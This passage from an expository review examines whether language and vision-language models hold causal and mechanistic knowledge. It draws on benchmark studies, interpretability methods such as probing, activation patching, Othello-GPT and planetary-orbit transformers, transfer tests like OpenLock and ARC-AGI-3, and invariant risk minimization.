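Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024) used pictures instead of code in *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. Their test, MechBench, has 155 questions about stability, pulleys, gears, levers, motion and liquids. In one kind of question, the test-taker sees several connected gears and must say which way one of them will turn. They tested 26 vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and nine college students. The students did better on all six topics. On pulleys, they got nearly 90% right, while the models averaged about 50%.

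Larger models generally did better, but size made almost no difference on gears or liquids. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models lack mental simulation, the ability to imagine how the parts of a device would move. Gears are a good test of this because a simple rule works in most cases. Neighboring gears turn in opposite directions, so alternating directions along a row predicts how any gear in it will turn. But if three gears all touch each other, none of them can turn, because two neighbors would have to turn the same way. Someone who applied the rule without checking all three gears would miss this.

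There is little evidence, however, that the models are particularly weak on gears. Their average accuracy on gears was about 55%, no lower than on pulleys, and the overall differences between topics were not statistically significant. The comparison with people also favors people, because the researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants could answer within 90 seconds. A model could also fail because it misread the picture.

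GPT-4o did particularly well on the pulley pictures, although it failed to tell working pulleys from useless ones in Robertson and Wolff's third experiment. Sun and colleagues suspect that models can take shortcuts on pulley questions because these questions are common in educational materials. The contrast between the two studies fits this suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because reading code and reading pictures are very different tasks.

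### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can use what they explain, though with concepts instead of devices. They first explain that exams work for people because a person who misunderstands a concept usually does so in a predictable way. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore reveal whether a person understands the concept.

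If language models can misunderstand a concept in ways people don't, they may answer some questions about it correctly and still fail on others. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After each correct definition, the researchers also tested whether the model could use the concept.

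| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first failure rate is double the actual error rate. Guessing would get half of those questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 represent chance. In one failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it didn't.

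The researchers also had models write examples and then judge, in a separate conversation, whether those examples fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the writing tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

In an automated version of the test, each model wrote new questions, answered them and graded its own answers. The test counts a grading mistake as a misunderstanding, even if the original answer was right. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model that understood the concept would have graded the answer correctly. But a model, like a person, can make a careless mistake about something it understands.

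For the models tested, a correct definition was poor evidence of the ability to use a concept. These results are less informative about mechanisms, because a definition describes what belongs in a category and not what depends on what, as a causal explanation does. Completing a rhyme also requires skill with the sounds of words, which a definition doesn't provide.

### Acting on an explanation

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on tasks in which it had to act on its explanations. In each round, the model read measurements, proposed a cause and chose a change. One task was to make programs run faster by adjusting a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. The other was to improve the training of a neural network.

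| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the compiler | 72% | 41% |
| Training the neural network | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model predicted that its changes would help the processor find data in its fastest memory more often. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the processor found data there only as often as before. In the other task, the model correctly blamed a new training method for making training unstable, but its remedy did not work, and the network's error on new data rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

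Chacón Sartori concludes that an explanation can be wrong even when the action succeeds, and right even when it fails. The compiler results look more like an associative substitute for mechanistic knowledge, since the model may have learned from its training text which settings usually help and the standard reasons for using them. But the available measurements showed little about what happened inside the processor, so an engineer might have given the same wrong explanation. A speedup of about 1% could also be ordinary variation in running time.

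The failures in the second task are weaker evidence against causal knowledge, since knowing what is wrong often leaves several possible remedies. The figures for explanations are also approximate, because an explanation counted as correct if the measurement it named changed as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. Chacón Sartori estimates that these figures could be off by 10 to 15 percentage points.

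### A test for one device

None of these studies has a model explain a device and then predict the effect of altering it. The hand air pump would suit such a test. Suppose the pump fills a closed tank that has no valve of its own and starts at outside air pressure. The pump's inlet valve lets air into the cylinder but not out, and its outlet valve lets air into the tank but not back. Pulling the handle lowers the pressure in the cylinder, so outside air pushes the inlet valve open and flows in. Pushing the handle raises the pressure, which closes the inlet valve and drives air through the outlet valve.

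| Change to the pump | What happens when someone keeps pumping |
|---|---|
| None | Pressure builds up in the tank |
| Remove the inlet valve and leave its hole open | Most of the air escapes through the hole, and hardly any enters the tank |
| Remove the outlet valve and leave its passage open | Pressure in the tank rises and falls with each stroke but does not build up |
| Turn both valves around | The pump draws air out of the tank |
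| Paint the cylinder red | Pressure builds up in the tank |

Someone who knew only that pumping fills a tank would get the first and last rows right and the other three wrong. A test based on Rozenblit and Keil's procedure could have four steps:

1. The model explains the unaltered pump as a chain of causes without gaps. It also estimates how many questions about altered pumps it will answer correctly.
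2. It answers the questions in separate conversations, with no explanation in the prompt, with its own explanation, or with an expert's.
3. It answers similar questions after reading about a pump with a different design, for which the correct answers are different.
4. People take the same written test.

The model's estimate would replace the self-rating with a prediction that researchers could check. If the model did well only with the expert's explanation, its own explanation probably left something out. If it failed even with the expert's explanation, it could not apply the mechanism, at least to questions in that form. If it kept giving the ordinary pump's answers for the pump with a different design, it would be relying on memory rather than the explanation.

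Some questions should leave out an essential fact, such as which way the outlet valve opens. The correct answer would then be "can't tell", as it was for the children who couldn't see the switch on the gear toy. The test should also include invented devices, because reversing the valves is a known way to make a vacuum pump, and a model could recall the result rather than work it out. People's results would matter as much as models' results, since the bicycle drawings suggest that many adults would get some of these questions wrong.

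## What do a model's internal computations show?

Two programs can reach the same answers by different procedures. In the collider questions, for example, the noisy-OR formula and reasoning by elimination can give nearly the same answers. Further questions can rule out particular shortcuts, but any finite set of answers fits more than one procedure. Keller and Eisenmann draw on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Behavior shows how well the system solves the problem but gives only indirect evidence about the procedure.

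Psychologists mostly have to work with such indirect evidence. Researchers who have a language model's weights can also record every number the network computes between the prompt and the answer, change some of those numbers, and see how the answer changes.

### Reading and changing activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise the list in a series of layers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. To find out whether the activations contain some piece of information, they train a probe, a small program that predicts the information from the activations. For example, a probe might predict whether the barometer needle in a story fell by itself or somebody pushed it. If its predictions are accurate on new stories, the activations contain that information.

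A network may not use a concept that a probe finds in its activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains this with Pearl's levels of causation. The probe finds an association between the activations and the concept, but the claim that the concept affects the output is about an intervention. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that confusing these two kinds of claim is a common source of false positives in interpretability research.

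Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer. If nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else.

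Patching is an intervention in Pearl's sense. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats a network as a structural causal model, with each activation as a variable and the network's calculations as the equations. Researchers therefore know the network's complete causal graph and can set any variable exactly, which is rarely possible in medicine or economics, but they don't know what the variables stand for.

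Researchers can also ablate a component by setting its output to zero. A small effect is hard to interpret because other components can compensate for the missing one, a form of self-repair that *The Hydra Effect* describes. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results can depend on which prompts researchers pair, how much of the network they replace, and how they measure the change.

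### Checking for a particular causal model

A method called causal abstraction tests whether a network's calculation follows a specific causal model. Suppose a prompt gives the values of A, D and C and asks for Y, where

B = A + D
Y = 3B + C.

The hypothesis is that the network computes B as an intermediate step and stores it in a particular place. To test this, researchers run the network on two prompts, then copy the activation at that place from the second run into the first.

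| | A | D | C | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Second prompt | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 37 |
| First prompt with B from the second | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 34 |

The hypothesis predicts an answer of 34, which neither prompt would produce alone. Copying only A would give 22, and copying the finished answer would give 37. An answer of 34 therefore suggests that the place holds B, or at least everything needed to calculate it.

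*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies this method to a language model that reads stories and answers questions about what the characters believe, such as what Bob thinks is in a bottle. It calls a causal model an abstraction of the network if every such swap gives the same output in both. Researchers can try only some of these swaps, so a good match supports the hypothesis only for prompts like those they tested.

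### Othello-GPT

The classic evidence that a network can build and use an internal model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. One move can therefore change many squares, but the game record lists only the square where the player placed the disc.

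Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model saw only lists of moves, never the board or the rules. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible openings, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorized games.

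A probe could read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. To test whether Othello-GPT used this board representation, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's reading of one chosen square changed, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59), so the network was not recalling familiar positions.

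The researchers had to edit several layers in a row, because after a single edit the next layer tended to restore the original disc. Their linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A probe may therefore fail because the model encodes the information in a different form from the one the probe tests for.

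Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained similar networks on pairs of games. In one pair, the games differed in whether players flip trapped discs or remove them. Probes trained on one game could edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes, so the network used much the same representation for both. In another pair, the rules were identical but one game scrambled the names of the squares. The activations for the two games differed by little more than a rotation. When the researchers applied that rotation to activations from the ordinary game, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly. Its representation of the board was evidently not tied to particular tokens, unlike the answers of models that fail when someone renames the variables.

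Knowing how the game works requires knowing the rules that turn one board into the next, as well as representing the board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move broke. The paper didn't test whether changing this information would change the network's moves, so its results show only that the information is present.

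Cao and colleagues also describe an earlier finding that the training data matter. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

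### Enough of the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained each network further on a small new task whose answers depended only on the state of an Othello board. A network that represents games by their board positions should then treat two games the same if they have reached the same position. On a measure of this where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.703, no better than one with no Othello training (0.708).

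When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to report the whole board, the networks often made errors that did not change which moves were legal. They conclude that the networks recover only enough of the board to find the next legal move.

This is compatible with the editing experiments. An error rate of 1.7% per square is about one wrong square per board, which may not affect the legal moves. The edits showed that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board to predict moves, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks would use such a representation when learning a different task. A network can use a causal model for the task it was trained on without using it to learn a new one.

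### Kepler or Newton

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment used planets. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

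where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would reproduce them, they found a different nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all.

The comparison was partly unfair because a second program, which recovered Newton's law, received the masses directly, while the first received only positions. Positions reveal very little about a planet's mass, since a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. But the missing masses don't fully explain the first program's error, because its predicted force should still have fallen with the square of the distance.

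People can predict a planet's orbit without knowing what forces act on it. Johannes Kepler described planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse can predict the rest of its path. Such a prediction is an associative substitute for knowledge of the mechanism, and it is extremely accurate as long as nothing disturbs the planet.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found another reason for the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and never fully learned which tokens stood for neighboring positions, so it could not calculate distances accurately. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions each one could use.

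| Past positions visible | How well probes read the force (R²) | How well probes read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The first row is what we would expect from the task. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only two positions has to supply the last term, which is proportional to the force. With 100 positions it can fit an ellipse instead, and the networks that did so made better long-range predictions. Predictive accuracy therefore favored the network with less of the mechanism.

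The study used only probes, so it shows that force and the ellipse are present in the networks' activations but not that the networks use them. Nudging a planet partway through its orbit would be a good test. A network that relied on the last two positions should predict accurately again as soon as it had two positions from after the nudge, while one that fitted an ellipse to all 100 positions would make errors because its fit would include the old path.

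### What makes a model's answers resemble people's?

All of these networks were small and learned from only one kind of data. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked inside language models as they answered questions about everyday causes. They first gave 142 people and 46 models short stories with a missing word and two possible completions. The 433 items covered topics such as spills, moving objects and directions. Some left out the outcome and others the cause.

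People chose correctly 71% of the time on average, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Changing one word could mislead both people and models. When soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove, nearly everyone said the soup would get warmer. When the soup was on the table, the answer should have been "colder", but people and models usually still said "warmer". The food or drink mattered too. With coffee on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. On questions about directions, people did better when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a painting. A second group of people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the same question again, so inattention does not explain these errors.

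Studdiford and Lupyan take this as evidence that people and models match patterns instead of applying an abstract causal model. But some of the answers counted as errors may come from reasonable readings of a very short story. A reader may assume that Ali turned on the stove because the stew was about to go on it, and stew is more likely than coffee to end up there. A reader with a good causal model of stoves could therefore answer "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the stories are somewhat ambiguous.

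They then examined attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. (They also call them neurons.) The main analysis used gemma-4-12b, an open model from Google, and had four steps:

1. For each story, the researchers wrote three versions with a change that alters the answer, such as "North" to "South", and three with a change that should not, such as "painting" to "mountain".
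2. They patched each head's activation from these versions into the original story and measured how much the model's preference between the two answers shifted.
3. They classed heads as abstraction-sensitive if changes of the first kind had more effect, and as content-sensitive if changes of the second kind did.
4. They removed increasing numbers of heads of each type and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's.

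The model had heads of both types. Removing content-sensitive heads weakened the model's match with people quickly, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than removing the same number of random heads. The result held on average across 15 open models. The activations of content-sensitive heads were also better than those of abstraction-sensitive heads at predicting which items people would find hard.

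This is good evidence about why the models resemble people, but much weaker evidence about why they give correct answers. Gemma-4-12b matched people best, yet it was right only 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A component that makes a model share people's mistakes improves the match and lowers the accuracy. The experiment also did not examine the internals of GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-R1, which matched people less well because they avoided many human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that they cannot say whether these two systems use abstract causal models.

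The effects on accuracy were less clear. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less harm than removing content-sensitive ones, which fits the pattern-matching view. But removing content-sensitive heads did only slightly more harm than removing random heads across the 15 models, and less harm in gemma-4-12b, so neither type was clearly responsible for the correct answers.

There are also other explanations for the small effect of removing abstraction-sensitive heads. Other heads may have compensated for them. Content-sensitive heads also tended to be in earlier layers, where removing a head can disrupt the computation in later layers. And a causal model of a particular situation needs content as well as structure, so a language model that no longer represents whether a story is about stew or coffee can't reason well about that story.

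### Looking for an intervention inside a large model

Language models' sensitivity to irrelevant content may come partly from their training method. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows that transformers trained to predict the next token do not learn to rely only on the causally relevant tokens before it. In an artificial setting where the relevant tokens were known, more data and larger networks did not solve the problem, but a modified training method did.

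*Vernier* (2026) examines a similar weakness in language models, whose answers to causal questions can change when the variables are renamed. The study looked for a single direction in the activations, a fixed list of numbers that could be added every time to make the answers agree. It found none for causal questions, although this kind of edit partly worked for non-causal ones. Further training did reduce the sensitivity to names. Researchers therefore can't remove the effect by subtracting a simple bias, but the model could still have a causal representation that is spread over many directions or that it uses only with some wordings.

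The most important variable for distinguishing seeing from doing is whether somebody set X from outside. Researchers could look for a model's representation of this variable by comparing a story in which a barometer needle falls by itself with one in which a child pushes it down. Patching the activation for "fell by itself" into the second story should make the model expect a storm. The same patch in a story about a thermostat should not change the model's prediction, because turning the dial warms the room whoever or whatever turns it. If the patch changed both predictions, the activation would not represent an intervention as a causal model does.

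## Do models carry a causal structure over to a new setting?

A model can succeed in one setting by remembering what worked there. When the objects look different and sit in different places, remembered moves are useless, and only knowledge of the underlying structure can help. Transfer to a new setting is therefore a better test of causal knowledge than a high score in a familiar one. Renaming the variables in Corr2Cause also changed the wording and kept the structure, but models didn't have to learn a structure in one setting and use it in another.

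Learners also pick up things other than structure from practice, such as how the controls work. A good transfer test therefore compares learners who practiced with the same structure as the test to learners who practiced just as much with a different one.

### Levers and a door

In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with OpenLock, a virtual escape room. Seven levers surround a robot arm, but only three or four of them work. In each attempt, the player moves two levers and tries the door, and then the room resets. The player has 30 attempts to find every combination that opens the door. Rooms with four working levers have three such combinations.

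| Structure | What opens the door |
|---|---|
| Common cause | Lever A, then B, C or D |
| Common effect | Lever B, C or D, then A |

The levers change places from room to room, but the causal structure stays the same. The follow-up paper, *Theory-based Causal Transfer* (2019), explains that this favors a learner who forms an abstract schema over one who memorizes the moves for a particular room.

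Of six groups of 40 students, two worked only in rooms with four working levers. The other four each practiced in six rooms with three working levers, all with the same structure, and then entered a four-lever room with either that structure or the other one. Students whose practice matched the final room's structure needed fewer attempts than students whose practice didn't, whichever structure that room had. Both had practiced the same amount, so the students had carried over something about the structure.

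Edmonds and colleagues also tested a standard reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error. It had far more practice than the students, but in the four-lever rooms it failed in a growing share of attempts as training went on. In the common-cause test, it opened the door in about 30% of attempts after both matching and mismatched practice. In the common-effect test, it did so in 42% of attempts after matching practice and 16% after mismatched practice, so the conclusion that it formed no useful abstraction may be too strong.

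### Language models in the same rooms

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave four language models text versions of the four-lever rooms and ran each model about 30 times per structure. In a second experiment, the prompt also listed the three solutions to another room with the same structure but a different arrangement of levers. The human figures come from the 2018 study.

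| | Average attempts without experience of the structure | Average attempts with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | −33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | −19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 | −18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | −10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | +11% |

Without earlier experience, Gemini 3 Flash found all three solutions every time, while 65% of people found all three. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also needed fewer attempts than people. But only people and Gemini improved significantly in the second experiment.

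The difference was clearest for the first solution. People found it in 5.0 attempts after practice, compared with 9.0 without, while no model improved significantly. Gemini improved on its second solution instead, from 3.3 attempts to 1.1. Xiang and colleagues call the gap qualitative and conclude that people apply a causal structure from the start, whereas models have to find one solution in the new room before they can use what they know.

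### Is the first solution a fair measure?

Gemini had less room to improve than people did. Without any help, it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than the students needed after practicing in six rooms.

Knowing the structure also helps less with the first solution than one might expect. Suppose a player can tell which four levers work and knows that the room has one of the two structures. The player moves two levers and tries the door, with four equally likely results:

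- The door opens.
- Only the second lever moves. Reversing the order will then open the door under either structure.
- In the other two cases, two candidates for lever A remain. The next attempt has an even chance of opening the door, and the one after that is certain to.

This takes (1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/4 = 2 attempts on average, and knowing the room's structure can't lower that average. The structure becomes useful after that. If the left lever followed by the right lever opens the door, the player should next try the left lever followed by a new one in a common-cause room, or a new lever followed by the right lever in a common-effect room.

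Knowledge of the structure should therefore help a player who already explores well to find the second solution. Gemini improved on that solution, finding it in nearly the minimum of one attempt. The pattern Xiang and colleagues call delayed transfer is thus close to what a causal model of the room would produce. Gemini was still slower than the ideal player on its first solution, but better exploration would have helped it more there than knowledge of the structure.

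Practice with the game may explain much of why the students found their first solutions faster. They had worked through six rooms and found the solutions themselves, while the models only read the solutions to one room. People in the study by Samiei and colleagues also did worse when they watched someone else's tests instead of choosing their own. The mismatched groups from 2018 could show how much practice alone helped with the first solution, but Edmonds and colleagues reported only the total number of attempts.

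The models were not tested in a mismatched condition. Giving Gemini solutions from a room with the other structure would show whether its gain came from the structure or just from seeing examples of valid moves. If it had carried over the structure, the mismatched examples should delay its second solution.

GPT-5.2's result is harder to dismiss because the model had plenty of room to improve. Without help, it needed an average of 19.7 attempts in common-effect rooms and failed to find all the solutions in a third of its runs. Giving it the complete solutions to an equivalent room didn't reduce its average number of attempts. It also did much worse when it worked from images alone, with success rates of 39% in common-cause rooms and 10% in common-effect rooms, compared with 100% and 67% in text. This drop is weaker evidence about its grasp of causal structure, because it may have misread the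 images.

Xiang and colleagues also take the models' uneven performance on the two structures as a sign of bias, because they found no significant difference between the structures in people. But Edmonds and colleagues found that students needed significantly more attempts for common-effect rooms than for common-cause rooms, both in the last of the five baseline rooms and in the transfer test.

### Games without instructions

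These four models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which have done very well on a larger test of learning by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, released this test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It has 135 games, 110 of them private. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. The player has to discover what the actions do and how to win.

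Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier, so transfer is part of the test. The scoring penalizes blind trial and error. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, up to a cap. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%.

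Each game has been completed by at least two human testers, but many people fail. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed all the levels in 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games. A score of 100% means matching the median person among those who finished each level, which is harder than matching the average tester. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

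The leading models all scored 0.5% or less in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that did about as badly. One replay shows why success on a single level can mislead. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

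### From under 1% to 100%

Six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup (ARC Prize, *Results*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup (ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 also scored above 97% in ARC Prize's results table, so the success isn't limited to one developer.

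The two setups differ mainly in memory. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that these two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Some failures on the standard setup therefore happen because the model loses track of what it has learned, not because it can't learn it.

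With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With the standard setup, it took notes in shorthand on object positions, the effects of controls and the steps of its plans. ARC Prize concludes that the model meets the test's requirement for "causal world models".

### How far does success show causal learning?

To finish a new level in fewer actions than a typical person, a model has to predict the results of many moves it hasn't yet tried in that arrangement. The private games have different rules from the public ones, so the models probably didn't rely on remembered solutions. These results are strong evidence that current models can learn how an unfamiliar system responds to their actions and use that knowledge in new arrangements.

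Practice on similar games may have contributed. ARC Prize suspects that models had trained on many tasks like those in its two earlier tests. In one run on ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colors, which the prompt never mentioned. Models released after March 2026 could also have practiced on games resembling ARC-AGI-3. Such practice could teach a general strategy for investigating games, as the recordings did in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, but the model would still have to discover each private game's rules.

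The games also leave out much of what makes causes hard to find elsewhere. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. The player chooses every action, as in the blicket games, so a model could score 100% and still confuse correlations with the effects of interventions when it reads hospital records. OpenLock is the stricter test of transfer in one respect. Objects in ARC-AGI-3 often look the same from one level to the next, so a model can succeed with a rule tied to a particular color or shape.

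A low score doesn't show that a model lacks the rules, either, because the score also depends on planning. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a program that correctly predicted all 252 moves recorded before it entered a new level. The model took 233 actions to finish the level when it worked out the route by hand, but only 65 when software searched for a route inside its program.

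### Rules that outlast the room

Schema is a system in which a language model writes the rules of an environment as a program, checks the program against all its observations so far, and uses the program to plan. Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 58.7% to 99.2%. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full system and 58.8% when it had to write the rules in prose instead.

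Checking against the full history prevents a model from replacing the real rule with one that fits only the current level. In one game with mirrors, a version without this check revised its program and predicted the current level better, but the program's agreement with the full history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

Zeng and colleagues' best example of transfer comes from MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. GPT-6 Astra, working with Schema, learned in one room that a player on ice keeps sliding until something blocks the way or the ice ends. About 25,000 actions later, it reached a different ice maze, added the new layout to its program, reused the old rule, and found a route of 38 actions. Every step went as the program predicted. This shows that the model had written the rule in a form general enough to work in a room it had never seen. Because the program had stored the rule in a file,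 the result doesn't show that the model would have remembered it unaided.

Similar abilities appear in text-based games. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 games with hidden rules, each of which at least one person solved on the first attempt. Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At its highest reasoning setting, the model won 19 without Schema and all 21 with it.

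Models can also bring expectations into a game before they have any evidence from it. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 and compared the recordings with language models' written reasoning. People correctly described a mechanism before first triggering it in 4% of cases, while five combinations of model and supporting software did so in 7% to 11%. The comparison is rough because people don't voice everything they think, and some of these early descriptions may be lucky guesses. But it counts against the general claim from the OpenLock study that models can use prior knowledge only after they have succeeded once in the new setting.

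## Does generalizing to new conditions require a causal model?

A rule about sliding on ice works in a new maze only if the ice there behaves the same way. Associations can also hold in new conditions, as long as whatever produces them is still present. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which people use it. An associative substitute for causal knowledge still works under some of these shifts but fails under others.

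### A digit and a color

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a simple example from images of handwritten digits. A program has to predict each image's label, 0 or 1. The researchers gave low digits (0 to 4) the label 0 and high digits the label 1, then switched a random quarter of the labels, so the digit predicts the label 75% of the time. They then colored each image red or green according to its label, with random exceptions, so that color predicted the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in another. In the test images, they reversed most of the colors, so color predicted the label only 10% of the time.

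Here the digit is a cause of the label, and the color is an effect of the label. Reversing the colors changes the equation for color but not the equation for the label. From the training set with the 90% match, we can calculate how often different predictors would be right after various changes. The last column is for someone who knows the causal model and what has changed, and who uses both features.

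| Change | Follow the digit | Follow the color | Know the causal model and the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| High digits become more common | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| The color matches the label 80% of the time | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Someone chooses the colors by tossing a coin | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| The color matches the label 10% of the time | 75% | 10% | 90% |
| The researchers switch 40% of the labels, not 25% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

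Following the color is the better rule as long as the color predicts the label more than 75% of the time. The digit rule is also vulnerable to some changes. In the last row, the link between the cause and the label has weakened, which lowers the accuracy of the digit rule but not of the color rule.

Ordinary training favors the color. When digit and color disagree in the 90% set, the color is right three times as often, so a model trained only to minimize errors should ignore the digit. A standard neural network trained on both sets classified 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images correctly. A network trained only on grayscale versions classified about 73% correctly in both training and testing.

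### What stays the same

The relation between digit and label is invariant, meaning that it is the same in every environment. More generally, a set of features is invariant if the expected outcome, given those features, does not depend on the environment. The complete set of an outcome's direct causes is invariant as long as nobody interferes with the outcome's own mechanism. In 2016 Jonas Peters and colleagues used this property to search for causes by looking for variables whose relation to the outcome stays the same across environments (Nastl and Hardt, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*).

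The two training sets make such a search possible for the digits because the color's accuracy differs between them and the digit's does not. Shuffling the sets together would hide this difference. If the color had matched 90% of the labels in both sets, it would have looked as stable as the digit. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for relying on features whose best use differs between the training sets. The network classified 70.8% of the training images and 66.9% of the test images correctly.

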